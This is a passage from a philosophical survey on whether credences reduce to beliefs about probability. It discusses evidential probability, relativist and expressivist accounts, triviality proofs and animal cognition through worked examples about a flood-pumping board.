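The remaining candidate is evidential probability. Buchanan and Dogramaci illustrate it with two coin tosses. The first, of a fair coin, determines whether the second will use a coin with two heads or one with two tails. After the first toss, the chance of heads on the second is either 0 or 1, and people could have any credence in heads. But if you don't know how the first toss came out, the probability of heads given what you know is 1/2. In their account, each proposition has an initial probability, which measures how plausible it is before any evidence. Its evidential probability is its initial probability conditional on a body of evidence.

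Lance reaches a similar notion by asking how we criticise people's bets. Suppose George has seen a coin land heads 100,000 times in a row and still bets on tails at even odds. His credences may be coherent, but we would still tell him that the evidence makes heads nearly certain and that even odds are not fair. Since we argue with George as we would about any other claim, Lance concludes that a judgment about fair odds should guide George's bets. He compares such judgments to judgments about the law. Legal facts depend on human practices, but a lawyer who states the law is not describing her own attitudes. She has to defend her claim with statutes and arguments, just as someone who calls a bet fair has to defend that claim with evidence.

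Lance also argues from nested judgments. Jane buys one of two coins from a crooked gambler and doesn't know which. She thinks it 40% probable that she has the fair coin and 60% probable that she has the one that lands heads nine times out of ten. Her probability for heads should then be 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.74. Lance argues that only a proposition can have a probability, so what Jane thinks 40% probable must be a proposition about a probability. However, the 0.5 and the 0.9 look like the chances of the two coins. The example shows that we have opinions about chances, which everyone grants, but it is weaker evidence that a credence is itself an opinion about a probability.

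Moon and Jackson use an arithmetic example to distinguish what they call epistemic probability from frequency and from purely logical notions. Before doing the calculation, Fred says that 567 × 123 is very unlikely to be 69,741. Afterwards he says that it very likely is. Both remarks seem reasonable, although the equation is necessarily true. Moon and Jackson mention four rough analyses of what Fred means, in terms of his knowledge, his total evidence, the confidence that an ideal thinker in his position would have, and the confidence that properly working faculties would produce. They don't commit to any of these. Moon accepts the theory they defend, while Jackson is a dualist who thinks that critics have dismissed it too quickly.

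Buchanan and Dogramaci say their view doesn't require evidence to always fix a precise probability. Perhaps nothing we know gives a precise probability to rain in Paris exactly 100 years from now, but then we probably have no precise credence in it either. They do assume that a body of evidence never gives one proposition two different probabilities, such as 10% and 25%.

### Whose evidence counts

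Suppose the chair has seen the radar images and the treasurer has seen only the noon forecast. Their credences in heavy rain are 0.9 and 0.2, exactly what their evidence supports. Moon and Jackson stipulate that the proposition a person believes is about that person's own evidence. The chair then believes that heavy rain is 90% probable given the chair's evidence, and the treasurer believes that it is 20% probable given the treasurer's. Both beliefs are true, so it is hard to see what they disagree about. Similarly, a deputy whose credence rose from 0.3 at noon to 0.7 at six o'clock would not have rejected anything she believed at noon.

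Moon and Jackson adopt the stipulation because ordinary speech leaves it unclear whose evidence matters. A hidden spy who hears someone say "There is probably no spy here" can rightly call that false, even though the speaker's evidence supports it.

Buchanan and Dogramaci avoid the stipulation by denying that a probability judgment is about evidence. They compare two children in different time zones who each believe that it is noon. Time zones affect whether each child is right, but neither child has any belief about time zones. Similarly, evidence affects whether "heavy rain is 90% probable" is true, but the judgment isn't about evidence. They use the philosopher John MacFarlane's idea of assessment sensitivity to specify whose evidence matters. On this view, an assessor should count a probability judgment as true if and only if it matches the probability given the assessor's own present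 evidence, no matter who made the judgment or when.

Suppose a regional controller has both board members' evidence, which together makes heavy rain 60% probable. The night turns out dry.

| Assessor | Probability of heavy rain given the assessor's evidence | The chair's "90% probable" | The treasurer's "20% probable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 90% | True | False |
| Treasurer | 20% | False | True |
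| Controller | 60% | False | False |
| Anyone who knows the night was dry | 0% | False | False |

No assessor can count both judgments as true, so the chair and the treasurer really disagree. The deputy's judgments at noon and at six o'clock conflict for the same reason.

A drawback of this explanation is that once people know that the night was dry, they have to call every forecast above 0% false, including the one that best fitted the evidence at the time. A board could not find out which of its members forecast well by asking in the morning whose judgments were true. It would have to use a measure such as squared error, or ask how well each judgment fitted the evidence then available, which is a question about a different proposition.

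Sarah Moss accounts for disagreement by taking the content of a credence to be a set of probability spaces. Each space consists of some possible worlds, the propositions about them that receive probabilities, and a function that assigns the probabilities. The content of the engineer's judgment is the set of spaces that give heavy rain a probability of 0.7. The content of the chair's judgment is a set that shares no spaces with the engineer's. Neither set depends on anyone's evidence.

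Moss objects to evidential accounts with a case of two demigods who believe all the same propositions, including those about what their shared evidence supports, but have different credences about rain. Buchanan and Dogramaci reply that this begs the question. If "rain is likely" expresses a proposition, then a demigod who thinks rain likely believes a proposition that the other does not. If it doesn't, the two can differ in something else they believe. Buchanan and Dogramaci also think their theory explains more about truth. Moss takes the content of the belief that rain is likely to be a set of probability spaces, which is no more true or false in itself than the number 5, so she can say only that the belief is true if and only if rain is likely. Buchanan and Dogramaci take the content to be a set of pairs, each a possible world and a body of evidence, and the belief is true at a pair if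 that evidence makes rain likely.

### Evidence that is too hard to work out

Konek also uses the example of Amy's parcel to argue that probability judgments are not about evidential probability. In Lennertz's version, the parcel has arrived if and only if the last digit of the prime number 2^82,589,933 − 1 is 1 or 3. Amy knows that a large prime must end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, but she hasn't worked out which digit this one ends in, so her credence that the parcel has arrived is 0.5. She also knows that her evidence settles whether it has arrived, because anyone who can multiply and subtract could find the digit. She therefore thinks that the evidential probability is either 0 or 1, not 0.5.

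A short cut gives the prime's last digit. The last digits of the powers of 2 repeat in the cycle 2, 4, 8, 6, and 82,589,933 is one more than a multiple of 4. So 2^82,589,933 ends in 2, and the prime, which is one less, ends in 1. Amy's evidence therefore entailed all along that the parcel had arrived.

Moon and Jackson reply to cases like this by including in the agent's evidence her knowledge that she can't tell which answer the relevant facts support. They suggest that her evidence as a whole may make the probability about 50%, which matches her credence. Buchanan and Dogramaci agree, and apply the reply to a meteorologist who knows that a drug has disrupted her ability to interpret her data.

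This reply is hard to reconcile with Buchanan and Dogramaci's own definition of evidential probability. If Amy's evidence entails that the parcel has arrived, then the probability that it has arrived, conditional on that evidence, is 1, and adding the fact that she finds the sum difficult can't lower it. The drug has no effect on the weather, so it is unclear why learning about the drug should change the probability of rain given the data. If evidential probability instead allows arithmetical truths to be improbable, as Fred's remark about 567 × 123 suggests, then an agent's judgments about it might break the laws of probability and still be true. That would undermine their explanation of why incoherent credences are irrational.

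Lennertz prefers to say that Amy accepts that the probability is 50% without believing it. Accepting a proposition means relying on it for a particular purpose, and people often do this with claims they think are false. Someone working out where a water balloon will land may accept Newton's laws while believing that Einstein's theory is closer to the truth. Lennertz also describes Zelda, who keeps getting either $45 or $55 when she calculates the tip for a table of five. Because her parking meter is running out, she accepts that the tip is $50 and asks each person for $10, although she is sure that $50 is wrong.

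This explains why Amy would take an even bet on the parcel or ask a neighbour to look for it. Lennertz leaves open whether her acceptance counts as a credence. If it does, some credences are not beliefs, and we need a reason why they should obey the laws of probability. Amy may do no harm by accepting both that arrival is 45% probable and that it is 55% probable, if either figure would lead her to phone the neighbour. If acceptance is not credence, Amy has no credence of 0.5 and only behaves as if she had one. Lennertz leans towards this second answer. It has a serious drawback, though, because our evidence often settles questions that we haven't worked out. Fred would lack a credence about 567 × 123 whenever he realised that the answer was certain one way or the other, even if he felt quite confident and had no decision to make.

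### Confidence that goes against the evidence

Amy doesn't know what her evidence supports, but suppose that the chair has a view about what hers supports. She has studied the barometer readings and the station's records, which she admits are her only evidence, and judges that they make heavy rain 30% probable. But her credence in heavy rain is 0.9, so she calls in the crew, offers bets at long odds and tells everyone that it will probably pour. If a credence is a belief about what one's own evidence supports, she must believe that her evidence makes heavy rain 90% probable, even though she believes that the probability on that evidence is only 30%. Moon and Jackson would have to say that she has contradictory beliefs about her evidence or deny that she is as confident as she seems.

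Buchanan and Dogramaci can describe her more easily because they don't identify credences with judgments about the evidence. On their view, she can believe that heavy rain is 90% probable while judging that her evidence supports only 30%, though this is akratic, like Taylor's belief about her friends.

They give several reasons for thinking that believing something is probable differs from believing that some body of evidence makes it probable. The truth of "heavy rain is 90% probable" varies with the assessor, whereas the truth of "heavy rain is 30% probable on the chair's evidence" does not. A belief that rain is probable also leads directly to action, while a belief about what some body of evidence supports is mainly useful for judging whether people are being reasonable. It may even be rational to hold a probability different from the one you think your evidence supports, if you can't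 tell exactly what your evidence is. For example, if you glance at an unmarked clock face, you learn roughly where the hand is, but you can't tell exactly how much you have learned. You might respond correctly to your evidence while having good grounds to think that it probably supports something else.

The chair can't be excused in this way, because she knows her evidence. By the standard that Buchanan and Dogramaci set for assessors, she ought to count her own belief that heavy rain is 90% probable as false. She is therefore irrational, but such a person could exist, which is what the example requires.

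Schwarz still thinks that the account makes the wrong kind of connection between credence and evidence. He points out that Carnap thought an agent's credences should ideally match what the evidence supports, while Ramsey and de Finetti disagreed. They were arguing about a norm, and neither side thought that credences are by definition beliefs about evidential support. Schwarz himself has argued that a rational agent should sometimes be confident of something they know to have a low evidential probability, but his objection requires only that we can understand an agent who bets heavily on *p*, says they are confident of it, and judges it improbable on any relevant evidence.

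The objection counts against a claim about meaning, but a reduction need not be a claim about meaning. Temperature, for instance, reduces to the motion of molecules, even though we can make sense of someone who denies that it does. Lennertz says he is making a claim about what credences are, not defining "credence". To refute that claim, Schwarz would need an agent who actually has the credence without the judgment.

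Even so, he has identified a weakness. The chair is supposed to believe that heavy rain is 90% probable, and this belief is supposed to be true or false depending on what the evidence supports. But she is an expert on her evidence, and she thinks it supports 30%. The only grounds for ascribing the 90% belief to her are her bets, orders and announcements, and anyone would ascribe a credence of 0.9 on the same grounds. Lance avoids this problem by allowing a person's probability judgments to differ from their betting dispositions, though he says the person is then irrational unless they change one or the other. On his view, the chair judges that heavy rain is 30% probable and is disposed to bet as if it were 90% probable. But then a state other than her judgment explains her behaviour, and that state is what many Bayesians mean by "credence".

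Schwarz also offers a repair, in which we assess "heavy rain is 90% probable" by a probability function instead of a body of evidence, and count it as true if the function gives heavy rain a probability of 0.9. The chair can then believe it whatever she thinks about her evidence. Schwarz is willing to grant this translation but not a reduction, because such a belief no longer represents the world as being one way or another, and so is not an ordinary belief.

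### A proof that no fixed proposition will do

Another difficulty arises for every candidate at once. Let *p* be the proposition that heavy rain will fall, and let *L* be the proposition that heavy rain is likely. Suppose that *L* is true in a fixed set of possible worlds, so that it is the same proposition whoever believes it and whenever they do. Suppose also that a rational agent is certain of *L* exactly when her credence in *p* is above 0.5, and that this remains so however she conditionalizes. The argument then has two steps:

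1. If the agent gives some credence to "*L* and not-*p*", she could learn it. She would then be certain of *L* with a credence of 0 in *p*, which breaks the rule. So her credence in "*L* and not-*p*" is 0.
2. If she gives some credence to "*p* and not-*L*", she could learn that. She would then be certain of *p* with a credence of 0 in *L*, which also breaks the rule. So her credence in "*p* and not-*L*" is 0.

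It follows that she treats *L* and *p* as the same proposition, and her credences in them are equal. This is absurd, because thinking that heavy rain is likely differs from thinking that it will fall. It is also inconsistent with ordinary credences. The engineer's credence in *p* is 0.7, so by the rule she is certain of *L*, and the two credences differ. The argument therefore rules out every credence between 0.5 and 1 and, when applied to not-*p*, every credence between 0 and 0.5. Someone could still have a credence of exactly 0.5 that a coin will land heads, but not if they have the same credence for a second, independent coin, because their credence that at least one will land heads would then be 0.75.

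In the evening the engineer is certain that heavy rain is likely, and in the morning she finds the basin dry. Conditionalizing on an ordinary fact never removes a certainty, so she is still certain that heavy rain is likely, although she knows that none fell. The case avoids the possible objection that nobody could learn something as odd as "heavy rain is likely and it won't fall", because she learns only that the basin is dry.

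Published proofs of this kind, called triviality results, are more general. *Credences are Beliefs about Probabilities* (Lennertz 2023) reconstructs three of them line by line. Mark Schroeder's proof concerns belief instead of certainty and applies to any exact credence *n* between 0 and 1. Suppose that believing some proposition *q* always goes with having a credence of *n* in *p*. If *q* is compatible with *p*, a rational agent could be certain of both. She would believe *q*, but her credence in *p* would be 1. If *q* is compatible with not-*p*, a rational agent could be certain of *q* and not-*p*, and her credence in *p* would be 0. Neither credence is *n*, so *q* is compatible with neither *p* nor not-*p*, which makes it a contradiction. The proof compares different possible agents, so it doesn't require anyone to learn anything. It also applies whether or not *q* mentions a probability.

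One of the results Goldstein (2019) proves in *Triviality Results For Probabilistic Modals* uses the threshold rule. Suppose belief requires a credence of at least 0.95, and let *q* be "heavy rain is 70% probable". If the engineer learned that heavy rain would fall, her credence in it would be 1, so she would not believe *q*, which means her credence in *q* would be below 0.95. The same would be true if she learned that heavy rain would not fall. Her present credence in *q* is the average of these two credences in *q*, weighted by 0.7 and 0.3, so it is also below 0.95. She therefore doesn't believe that heavy rain is 70% probable, although her credence in heavy rain is 0.7.

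Jeffrey Russell and John Hawthorne start from the principle that one's credence in *p*, conditional on *p* being 70% probable, should be 0.7. Suppose that someone knows that no heavy rain fell but leaves open that heavy rain is 70% probable. By the principle, their credence in heavy rain conditional on that probability should be 0.7, but it is 0 because they are certain that none fell. So if the principle holds, nobody who knows that *p* is false can leave open that *p* is 70% probable, and "*p* is 70% probable" would have to entail *p*.

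A similar principle is plausible for chance, but it needs an exception. Someone who knows that the night was dry can believe that the chance of heavy rain was 70% the evening before, but should not be 70% confident that it rained heavily. An account on which credences are probability judgments can't allow this exception, because on that account a person has a credence exactly when they make the matching probability judgment.

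### What to give up

Lennertz rejects the assumption that *L* is fixed. The proofs show that no single proposition corresponds to a credence of 0.7 in heavy rain whatever the agent's other credences and evidence are. But an agent with particular credences and evidence may still have a suitable proposition. In the evening, the engineer believes that heavy rain is likely given her evidence that evening. She can still believe this in the morning, and it is still true, but her credence is now a belief about her morning evidence, which includes a dry basin.

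To show that this is consistent, Lennertz gives a model with three equally probable worlds, which we can think of as a dry night, a night of light rain and a night of heavy rain. The agent's credence that it will rain is 2/3. It falls to 1/2 if she learns that there won't be light rain, or if she learns that there won't be heavy rain. In the first case, "rain is 50% probable" is the set of the dry and heavy-rain worlds, and in the second it is the set of the dry and light-rain worlds. Each set is also the proposition she has learned. Someone who started with other credences could believe the same proposition and be 80% confident of rain. Lennertz calls the model illustrative and acknowledges that he has no general proof that propositions of the right kind are always available.

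His solution makes disagreement hard to explain, since people with different evidence again believe different propositions. Lennertz replies that the contents of beliefs often shift without anyone noticing. If Francesca thinks "I am sitting on the couch now" and thinks it again ten minutes later, she has two different beliefs, because they are about different times. He describes several possible explanations of disagreement. Speakers may assume that they share their evidence, or may be talking about the evidence they will have by the time they must decide. Or one of them may be refusing to reason from the figure that the other proposes. These explanations suit a board that meets to decide about the pumps, but they fit less well when the deputy rejects her own noon judgment or an eavesdropper rejects the judgment of people he will never meet.

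Moss rejects the assumption that *L* is a set of worlds. If contents are sets of probability spaces, "heavy rain is likely" is true of a space as a whole and is not one of the propositions to which the space gives a probability. When the engineer learns that no heavy rain fell, each of her spaces changes to give heavy rain a probability of 0, and "heavy rain is likely" stops being true of any of them. So in the morning she is no longer certain that heavy rain is likely. This account requires Moss to replace propositions as the basic objects of belief, which she calls "a fairly radical conclusion". She also has to explain truth and consistency for the new contents without appealing to the worlds in which they are true.

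Relativists such as Buchanan and Dogramaci also deny that *L* is a set of worlds. They use sets of pairs, each consisting of a world and a body of evidence. They say that Schroeder's and Goldstein's proofs don't apply to their view, because those proofs assume that contents are sets of worlds and that relativism is false. But using pairs gives the right answer only if learning also changes the evidence in each pair. Suppose the engineer has credences in sets of pairs and learns that heavy rain didn't fall. If she only conditionalizes on this, she discards the pairs whose worlds contain heavy rain, but the remaining pairs still contain last night's evidence, on which heavy rain was likely.

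Goldstein (2021), in *Epistemic Modal Credence*, develops a theory of this sort and accepts the consequence that a rational agent can become irrational by conditionalizing. Goldstein and Santorio (2021), in *Probability for epistemic modalities*, likewise replace conditionalization with a new rule, which agrees with it when only ordinary factual statements are involved. The relativist can therefore keep conditionalization for opinions about the weather, but not for opinions about what is likely. Goldstein's earlier paper finds a worse consequence for dynamic semantics, which explains a sentence by how it changes a body of information. On that approach, the links between credence and judgments of probability can hold only if words such as "probably" break the laws of probability. Buchanan and Dogramaci's account of coherence relies on those laws, but Goldstein doesn't claim that this result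 extends to relativism.

Expressivists deny that there is a proposition *L*. They think someone who says "heavy rain is likely" expresses a high credence in heavy rain and does not describe anything. Schroeder tentatively favours this kind of view. On it, credences and what we call judgments of probability are still equivalent, because they are the same state. But as Moon and Jackson point out, if belief is an attitude to propositions, credences no longer reduce to beliefs.

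Expressivists have to account for ordinary speech. Buchanan and Dogramaci observe that assertion doesn't come in degrees. A member who tells the board that heavy rain is very likely asserts just that, rather than asserting "it will rain heavily" to a high degree, and the board can believe what she said. This is easy to explain if the probability is part of what she asserts and what they believe. Lennertz adds that people have more complicated opinions, for instance that a flood is 50% likely if heavy rain is at least twice as likely as light rain. If no proposition corresponds to this opinion, expressivists seem to need a new attitude for it, and another for each further complication. Lennertz thinks a more promising approach for them is to treat each such opinion as a condition on all of the agent's credences together, though he is unsure whether that could describe people whose credences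 are incoherent.

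## What a probability judgment requires of a thinker and what it does

A dog that hears someone open a tin may be more confident that it will soon eat than that it will go for a walk. It may well lack the concept of probability. If so, it has credences without making judgments about probability, and this would refute both the reduction and the equivalence, whatever kind of probability the judgments are about.

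David Christensen's example of someone with a credence of 0.4 that Jocko cheated supports a more general objection, that people seem able to be confident of something with only the concepts they need to think about it. Moon and Jackson reply by adding detail to the example. Someone with fairly low confidence that Jocko cheated has probably seen something suspicious, and it is natural to add that they think there is a small likelihood that he did. If their credence is exactly 0.4, they must have unusual evidence, for instance that four in ten of some group cheat and that Jocko belongs to it, and then they surely believe there is a 40% chance that he cheated.

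Keith Frankish raises the objection about children and animals. Moon and Jackson have a good answer for children. A fairly young child can think that Sally is probably at the mall, might be at home and couldn't be at the North Pole, without knowing any arithmetic. Moon and Jackson are open to saying the same of some animals. Seth Yalcin imagines remarking, as his dog approaches, "Fido thinks I might give him a bone", and few people would object. On Moon and Jackson's view, Fido would need a simple concept of what might happen, but not the concepts of knowledge or evidence that philosophers use to analyse it.

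Simpler creatures are a harder case. Suppose bees always try a patch of flowers that has nectar nine times in ten before one that has it five times in ten. They seem to be more confident of finding nectar in the first. Moon and Jackson suggest that a mechanism inside the bee may track the frequencies without the bee being confident of anything. Similarly, your hand jerks back from a hot stove before you believe the stove is hot. They think any animal sophisticated enough to have real confidence probably also has a simple concept of likelihood.

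This claim needs independent support. Otherwise, it is just a way to reclassify every counterexample. According to Moon and Jackson, a real counterexample would require an animal that lacks even the concept of "might" and whose behaviour comes from its own mental states, not from a mechanism inside it. Such an animal is easy to imagine. Suppose Fido goes to Fred when he is hungry, waits at Fred's door when he wants company, and stops doing both after Fred has ignored him a few times. His state then responds to evidence and combines with different desires, as a credence does, but nothing he does requires him to think of anything as likely.

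Buchanan and Dogramaci accept that every creature with a credence has a concept of probability. They deny that it also needs the concept of evidence, since a probability judgment, like a child's belief that it is noon, is not about everything its truth depends on. They think it is reasonable to require a concept of probability, since a thought such as "it might rain, but the chance is low" takes some sophistication. They add that we can ascribe such thoughts only by using a word like "chance" ourselves. But we also say that a dog is chasing the postman, even though the dog has no concept of a postal service. Buchanan and Dogramaci would reply that they mean ascriptions that capture how the thinker sees things. The two sides dispute whether "Fido thinks Fred is likelier to feed him" is an ascription of that kind.

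Philip Pettit wrote in 2007 that ascribing beliefs about propositions is plausible only for creatures that can think about propositions. When Fido expects a bone, the content of his expectation is a proposition, but he has probably never thought about it. If judging that a bone is 70% probable means judging that a proposition has a certain probability, Fido cannot do it. One reply is that "probably" may work like "not". Someone who thinks that it won't rain is thinking about the weather, not calling a proposition false. This reply is more convincing for "probably" than for "70% probable". If Pettit's restriction is right, the clerk can still record Fido's confidence as probability judgments, but her record will be a model of Fido and not a list of things he judges.

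### Thoughts that are almost too complex

An adult who has the concept of probability may still be unable to apply it to a very complex thought. In *Why Credences Are Not Beliefs*, Jackson (2022) imagines Sally telling her mother about a quarrel between two friends. Sally says that Billy claims that Erica claims to know that he thinks she is angry with him. Her mother can just about follow this, but she is only moderately confident that it is true because she knows Sally tends to take Billy's side. Jackson calls a proposition an edge-proposition for someone who can grasp it but cannot grasp anything more complex. Adding "it is probable that" makes a proposition more complex. So if Sally's report is an edge-proposition for her mother, she can have a credence in it but cannot form the matching probability judgment.

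This argument works against any theory that identifies a credence in *p* with a belief in something more complex than *p*. It needs only one possible case, and Jackson admits that Sally's mother may not be a perfect one, because she could perhaps grasp the same claim with a "not" added. This is a problem because "probably" seems to add no more complexity than "not". If the mother couldn't grasp the negation of what Sally said, she couldn't believe it was false, and it would be less clear that she has a moderate credence in it.

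Buchanan and Dogramaci reply that we would normally ascribe the mother's credence by saying she thinks there is a fair chance Sally's report is true. They think that insisting she could have the credence without the belief begs the question. The mother could also think "that's probably true", where "that" refers to whatever Sally has just said. This thought is simple enough, but someone who hadn't understood a word of the report could have it too, so it is not the judgment Jackson says is missing.

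### Credences that depend on a name

Anna Mahtani argues in *The Objects of Credence* that credence ascriptions are opaque, meaning that they depend on how we refer to a thing. George Orwell was the pen name of Eric Blair, so "Orwell is a writer" and "Blair is a writer" are true in exactly the same possible worlds. Someone who doesn't know that the two names refer to the same man may have a credence of 0.8 in the first and 0.1 in the second. But probability theory usually treats propositions as sets of possible worlds, and on that treatment the two sentences express the same proposition, which can have only one probability.

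The problem remains when the credences are restated as judgments. If "Orwell is a writer" and "Blair is a writer" express one proposition, the judgments "80% probable" and "10% probable" contradict each other, and the person seems irrational just because she doesn't know that Orwell is Blair's pen name. She would also pay 80 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if Orwell is a writer and sell a matching ticket about Blair for 10 cents. Either both tickets pay or neither does, so she is certain to lose 70 cents, though she could not have foreseen this by thinking carefully.

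List (2023), in *Probabilistically coherent credences despite opacity*, responds by constructing the possible worlds from sentences. He starts with the sentences the agent considers and their negations, and asks which combinations are tenable for her, meaning roughly that she cannot currently rule them out. A sentence and its negation are never tenable together, and every tenable combination must be part of a complete one, which is also tenable and contains either each sentence or its negation. These complete combinations serve as the worlds.

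Someone who hasn't heard that Orwell is Blair has four worlds to consider. She might give a probability of 0.08 to both being writers, 0.72 to only Orwell being one, 0.02 to only Blair and 0.18 to neither. Her credence is then 0.80 that Orwell is a writer and 0.10 that Blair is, and she obeys the laws of probability. Once she learns that they are the same man, only the "both" and "neither" worlds remain, and conditionalizing gives her a credence of about 0.31 that he is a writer, under either name. By contrast, her credences in "Orwell is a writer" and "Orwell is an author" should match from the start, because she can see that the two sentences mean the same.

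List's method also helps with Amy, whose parcel has arrived if and only if a large prime ends in 1 or 3. She hasn't worked out the last digit, so 1, 3, 7 and 9 are all tenable for her. If she gives each a probability of 1/4, she has a coherent credence of 0.5 that the parcel has arrived. So someone can be uncertain about arithmetic without breaking the laws of probability. Such uncertainty had seemed to be a problem for treating credences as judgments about evidential probability. However, the probabilities now depend on what Amy has worked out as well as on her evidence. List expects the objection that this makes possibility too subjective. He replies that we can still compare two agents by asking whether one finds tenable everything that the other does.

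### The argument from speech

Buchanan and Dogramaci put the probability in the content of what we assert and believe because assertion doesn't come in degrees. They also point out that we ordinarily describe other people by saying things like "Willem thinks there's a 90% chance of rain", which puts the number in the content. Verbs such as "doubt" put the degree in the attitude, but English has too few of them to distinguish 90% from 91%. Buchanan and Dogramaci seem too quick to dismiss "Willem is 90% confident that it will rain" as invented language. Jackson, in *The Cognitive Science of Credence*, advises psychologists to ask people how confident they are, perhaps on a scale from 0 to 100, because this is easier than teaching them the word "credence". She also warns that the way people talk about confidence may be a poor guide to what it is.

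Conditionals provide better evidence that "probably" does not simply report the speaker's confidence. A board member at the pumping station can reasonably say, "If the level gauge has failed without my noticing, the basin is probably full." She should not say, "If the level gauge has failed without my noticing, I'm confident that the basin is full," because a failure she hadn't noticed would leave her just as confident as before that the basin was not full.

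Expressivists can accept this, because they think "probably" expresses confidence without reporting it, as "ouch" expresses pain. Yalcin, an expressivist, finds it no more puzzling how "it will probably rain" expresses a high credence than how a plain assertion expresses a plain belief. The conditional about the gauge would then express high confidence that the basin is full, on the supposition that the gauge has failed. To explain how a hearer can believe what a speaker said, an expressivist can say that the two share a level of confidence and that "what she said" is a convenient name for it. But this departs from the ordinary understanding of the words, which the belief-first view preserves.

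Pettit's lecture handout *Minds that speak decide about how to judge and what to think* suggests how speech could be yes-or-no even if the states that guide action are not. He imagines creatures like us who act on representations of their surroundings but cannot speak, and asks what would change if they could. They would need others to trust them, so they would generally have to be ready to act on what they said. This doesn't require certainty, because on Pettit's account someone who judges that *p* has one of a range of credences, any of which would lead them, given the stakes, to act as they would if they were certain of *p*.

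At the pumping station, anyone whose credence in heavy rain is above 0.8 would pay the £8,000 for pumping, just as someone certain of it would. If pumping cost only £5,000, a credence above 0.5 would be enough. By this standard, the engineer, whose credence is 0.7, could say "it will rain heavily" if pumping cost £5,000 but not if it cost £8,000.

Pettit's account explains plain assertions, but "it will probably rain" expresses a degree of confidence in a yes-or-no form, and we still have to choose between Yalcin's explanation of it and Buchanan and Dogramaci's. We also can't use an argument based on speech to draw conclusions about a dog like Fido, because dogs don't speak.

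### What we can introspect

Buchanan and Dogramaci explain our inability to introspect exact credences by saying that we often represent rain as likely without representing how likely it is. They add that we can usually tell whether we fear something or merely wonder about it, so if each degree of confidence were a different attitude, we should be able to tell which one we have.

Moon and Jackson add that the belief-first view explains how we know our credences as well as we do. Frank Ramsey pointed out that strength of feeling is a poor guide to confidence, since people feel almost nothing about the things they take for granted. But a basketball fan can notice that she thinks the Lakers are likely to win and infer that she is confident they will.

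Credence-first philosophers can reply that a credence is a disposition, not a sensation. Ramsey described the degree of a belief as roughly the extent to which we are prepared to act on it, and people often cannot introspect exactly what they are prepared to do. Few could say how heavy a suitcase would have to be for them to put it down. The same is true of desires. The treasurer cannot tell by introspection whether she wants a dry basement 1.4 or 1.5 times as much as a quiet evening. Buchanan and Dogramaci say that the more plausible it is that an attitude itself comes in degrees, the easier its degree is to introspect, but that fits fear better than desire.

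People's choices may also be more exact than their reports. Suppose the engineer can say only that heavy rain is "fairly likely". She must choose between a prize if it rains heavily and the same prize if one of her tickets wins a fair 100-ticket lottery. She chooses the rain when she has 69 tickets or fewer and the lottery when she has 71 or more. If she represents heavy rain only as fairly likely, something else must explain why she switches at around 70. She might form a more exact judgment when she has to choose. But if she always switched at the same point without calculating, a standing credence would be a better explanation. Whether people are that consistent is an empirical question. List is inclined to think that real people's beliefs are better modelled in another way, for instance as yes-or-no beliefs with operators that express degrees of certainty.

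### Being unsure of the probability

Suppose that a board member is 90% sure that the rain radar is working. If it is, its images make heavy rain 70% probable, and if it isn't, her other evidence makes heavy rain only 20% probable. She is therefore 90% sure that the probability is 0.7 and 10% sure that it is 0.2. Her credence in heavy rain should be

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65.

If she tells the board that she is fairly sure the figure is 70%, the clerk may write that she "judges that heavy rain is 70% probable". Anyone who translates that entry back into a credence will give her 0.7 instead of 0.65. If pumping cost £6,800, this would change the vote they expected from her, because the expected damage is £7,000 at a credence of 0.7 and £6,500 at 0.65. The clerk's entry may still be correct under the threshold rule. If the threshold is 0.9 or lower, the member does believe that the probability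 of heavy rain is 0.7, even though her credence in heavy rain is 0.65.

Julia Staffel makes a similar objection to every interpretation of probability. She says someone can have a degree of confidence in *p* while being uncertain what probability to assign to it. Moon and Jackson answer that a person who is unsure of the probability can still believe that *p* might be true, which gives them some credence above 0. But that belief doesn't account for the member's credence of exactly 0.65.

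Their reply to cases like Amy's works better. They counted her inability to tell what the facts support as part of her evidence. The board member's doubts about the radar are likewise part of her evidence. Her 0.7 is the probability of heavy rain assuming the radar works, but the judgment that matches her credence is that heavy rain is 65% probable on all her evidence. The clerk recorded the wrong judgment. Belief-first philosophers can also deny that she judges heavy rain to be 70% probable at all. On their view, being 90% sure that heavy rain is 70% probable is judging that claim to be 90% probable, and someone can do that without accepting the claim outright.

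The member could also doubt the new figure. Suppose she is 80% sure that 0.65 is right and 20% sure that she has misjudged the radar and the figure should be 0.55. Her credence is then 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.55, or 0.63. The judgment that matches this credence must be about a probability that also accounts for this second doubt, and a doubt about 0.63 would change the figure again.

The belief-first view doesn't require every credence to come with a further credence about its own accuracy, which would mean that nobody could have one credence without having infinitely many. Buchanan and Dogramaci hold that degrees occur only in the contents of beliefs, so the member either judges that heavy rain is 63% probable or doesn't. She may also have a view about how likely that judgment is to be right, but she doesn't need one, and the series of such views ends when she has no further doubts.

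She may still hold the judgment more or less firmly. One member may base a figure of 65% on thirty years of records and another on a hunch. If the barometer falls, the first may move to 66% and the second to 80%. The two therefore differ in how likely they think heavy rain is on the supposition that the barometer falls. The clerk can record these conditional opinions as judgments or as conditional credences, but recording only "65%" omits them in either format.

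### Acting on a probability judgment

To calculate an expected loss, a decision-maker needs a number for each possible outcome, which a probability judgment can supply as well as a credence can. The engineer can judge that heavy rain is 70% probable, multiply £10,000 by 0.7 and vote to leave the pumps off. Moon and Jackson argue that such judgments can therefore fill most of the roles that philosophers assign to credences. They also cite Richard Holton, who points to empirical evidence that people reason about probabilities using beliefs whose contents include the probabilities. Lennertz thinks that the belief-first view requires probability judgments to play the same role as credences, and that their doing so is not an argument for the view.

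This condition is hard to meet. The engineer's judgment that heavy rain is 70% probable guides her choice only if she is disposed to give a flood a weight of 0.7 when she compares her options. The roulette gambler judged that red was 49% probable but bet as if it were 80% probable, so his judgment did not guide him. Buchanan and Dogramaci hold that a belief that something is probable leads directly to action, so they would have to say either that the gambler also believed that red was 80% probable or that his bets did not reveal a credence. Only his bets support the first answer, which had the same weakness in the case of the chair who was confident of rain against her own evidence.

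Schwarz also objects that, in standard decision theory, what an agent should do depends only on their credences and utilities. If credences are beliefs about probability, only those beliefs help to explain rational action, and all other beliefs are "idle wheels". For example, the treasurer believes that heavy rain will not fall, but judges that it has a 20% probability. If pumping cost only £1,500, she should vote to run the pumps, because the expected damage is £2,000. Her plain belief does not help to explain her vote and, if anything, counts against it. A belief-first philosopher could give plain beliefs a role in choice, but Schwarz replies that this would mean reworking decision theory, and beliefs about probability would then no longer play the part that credences play in the standard theory.

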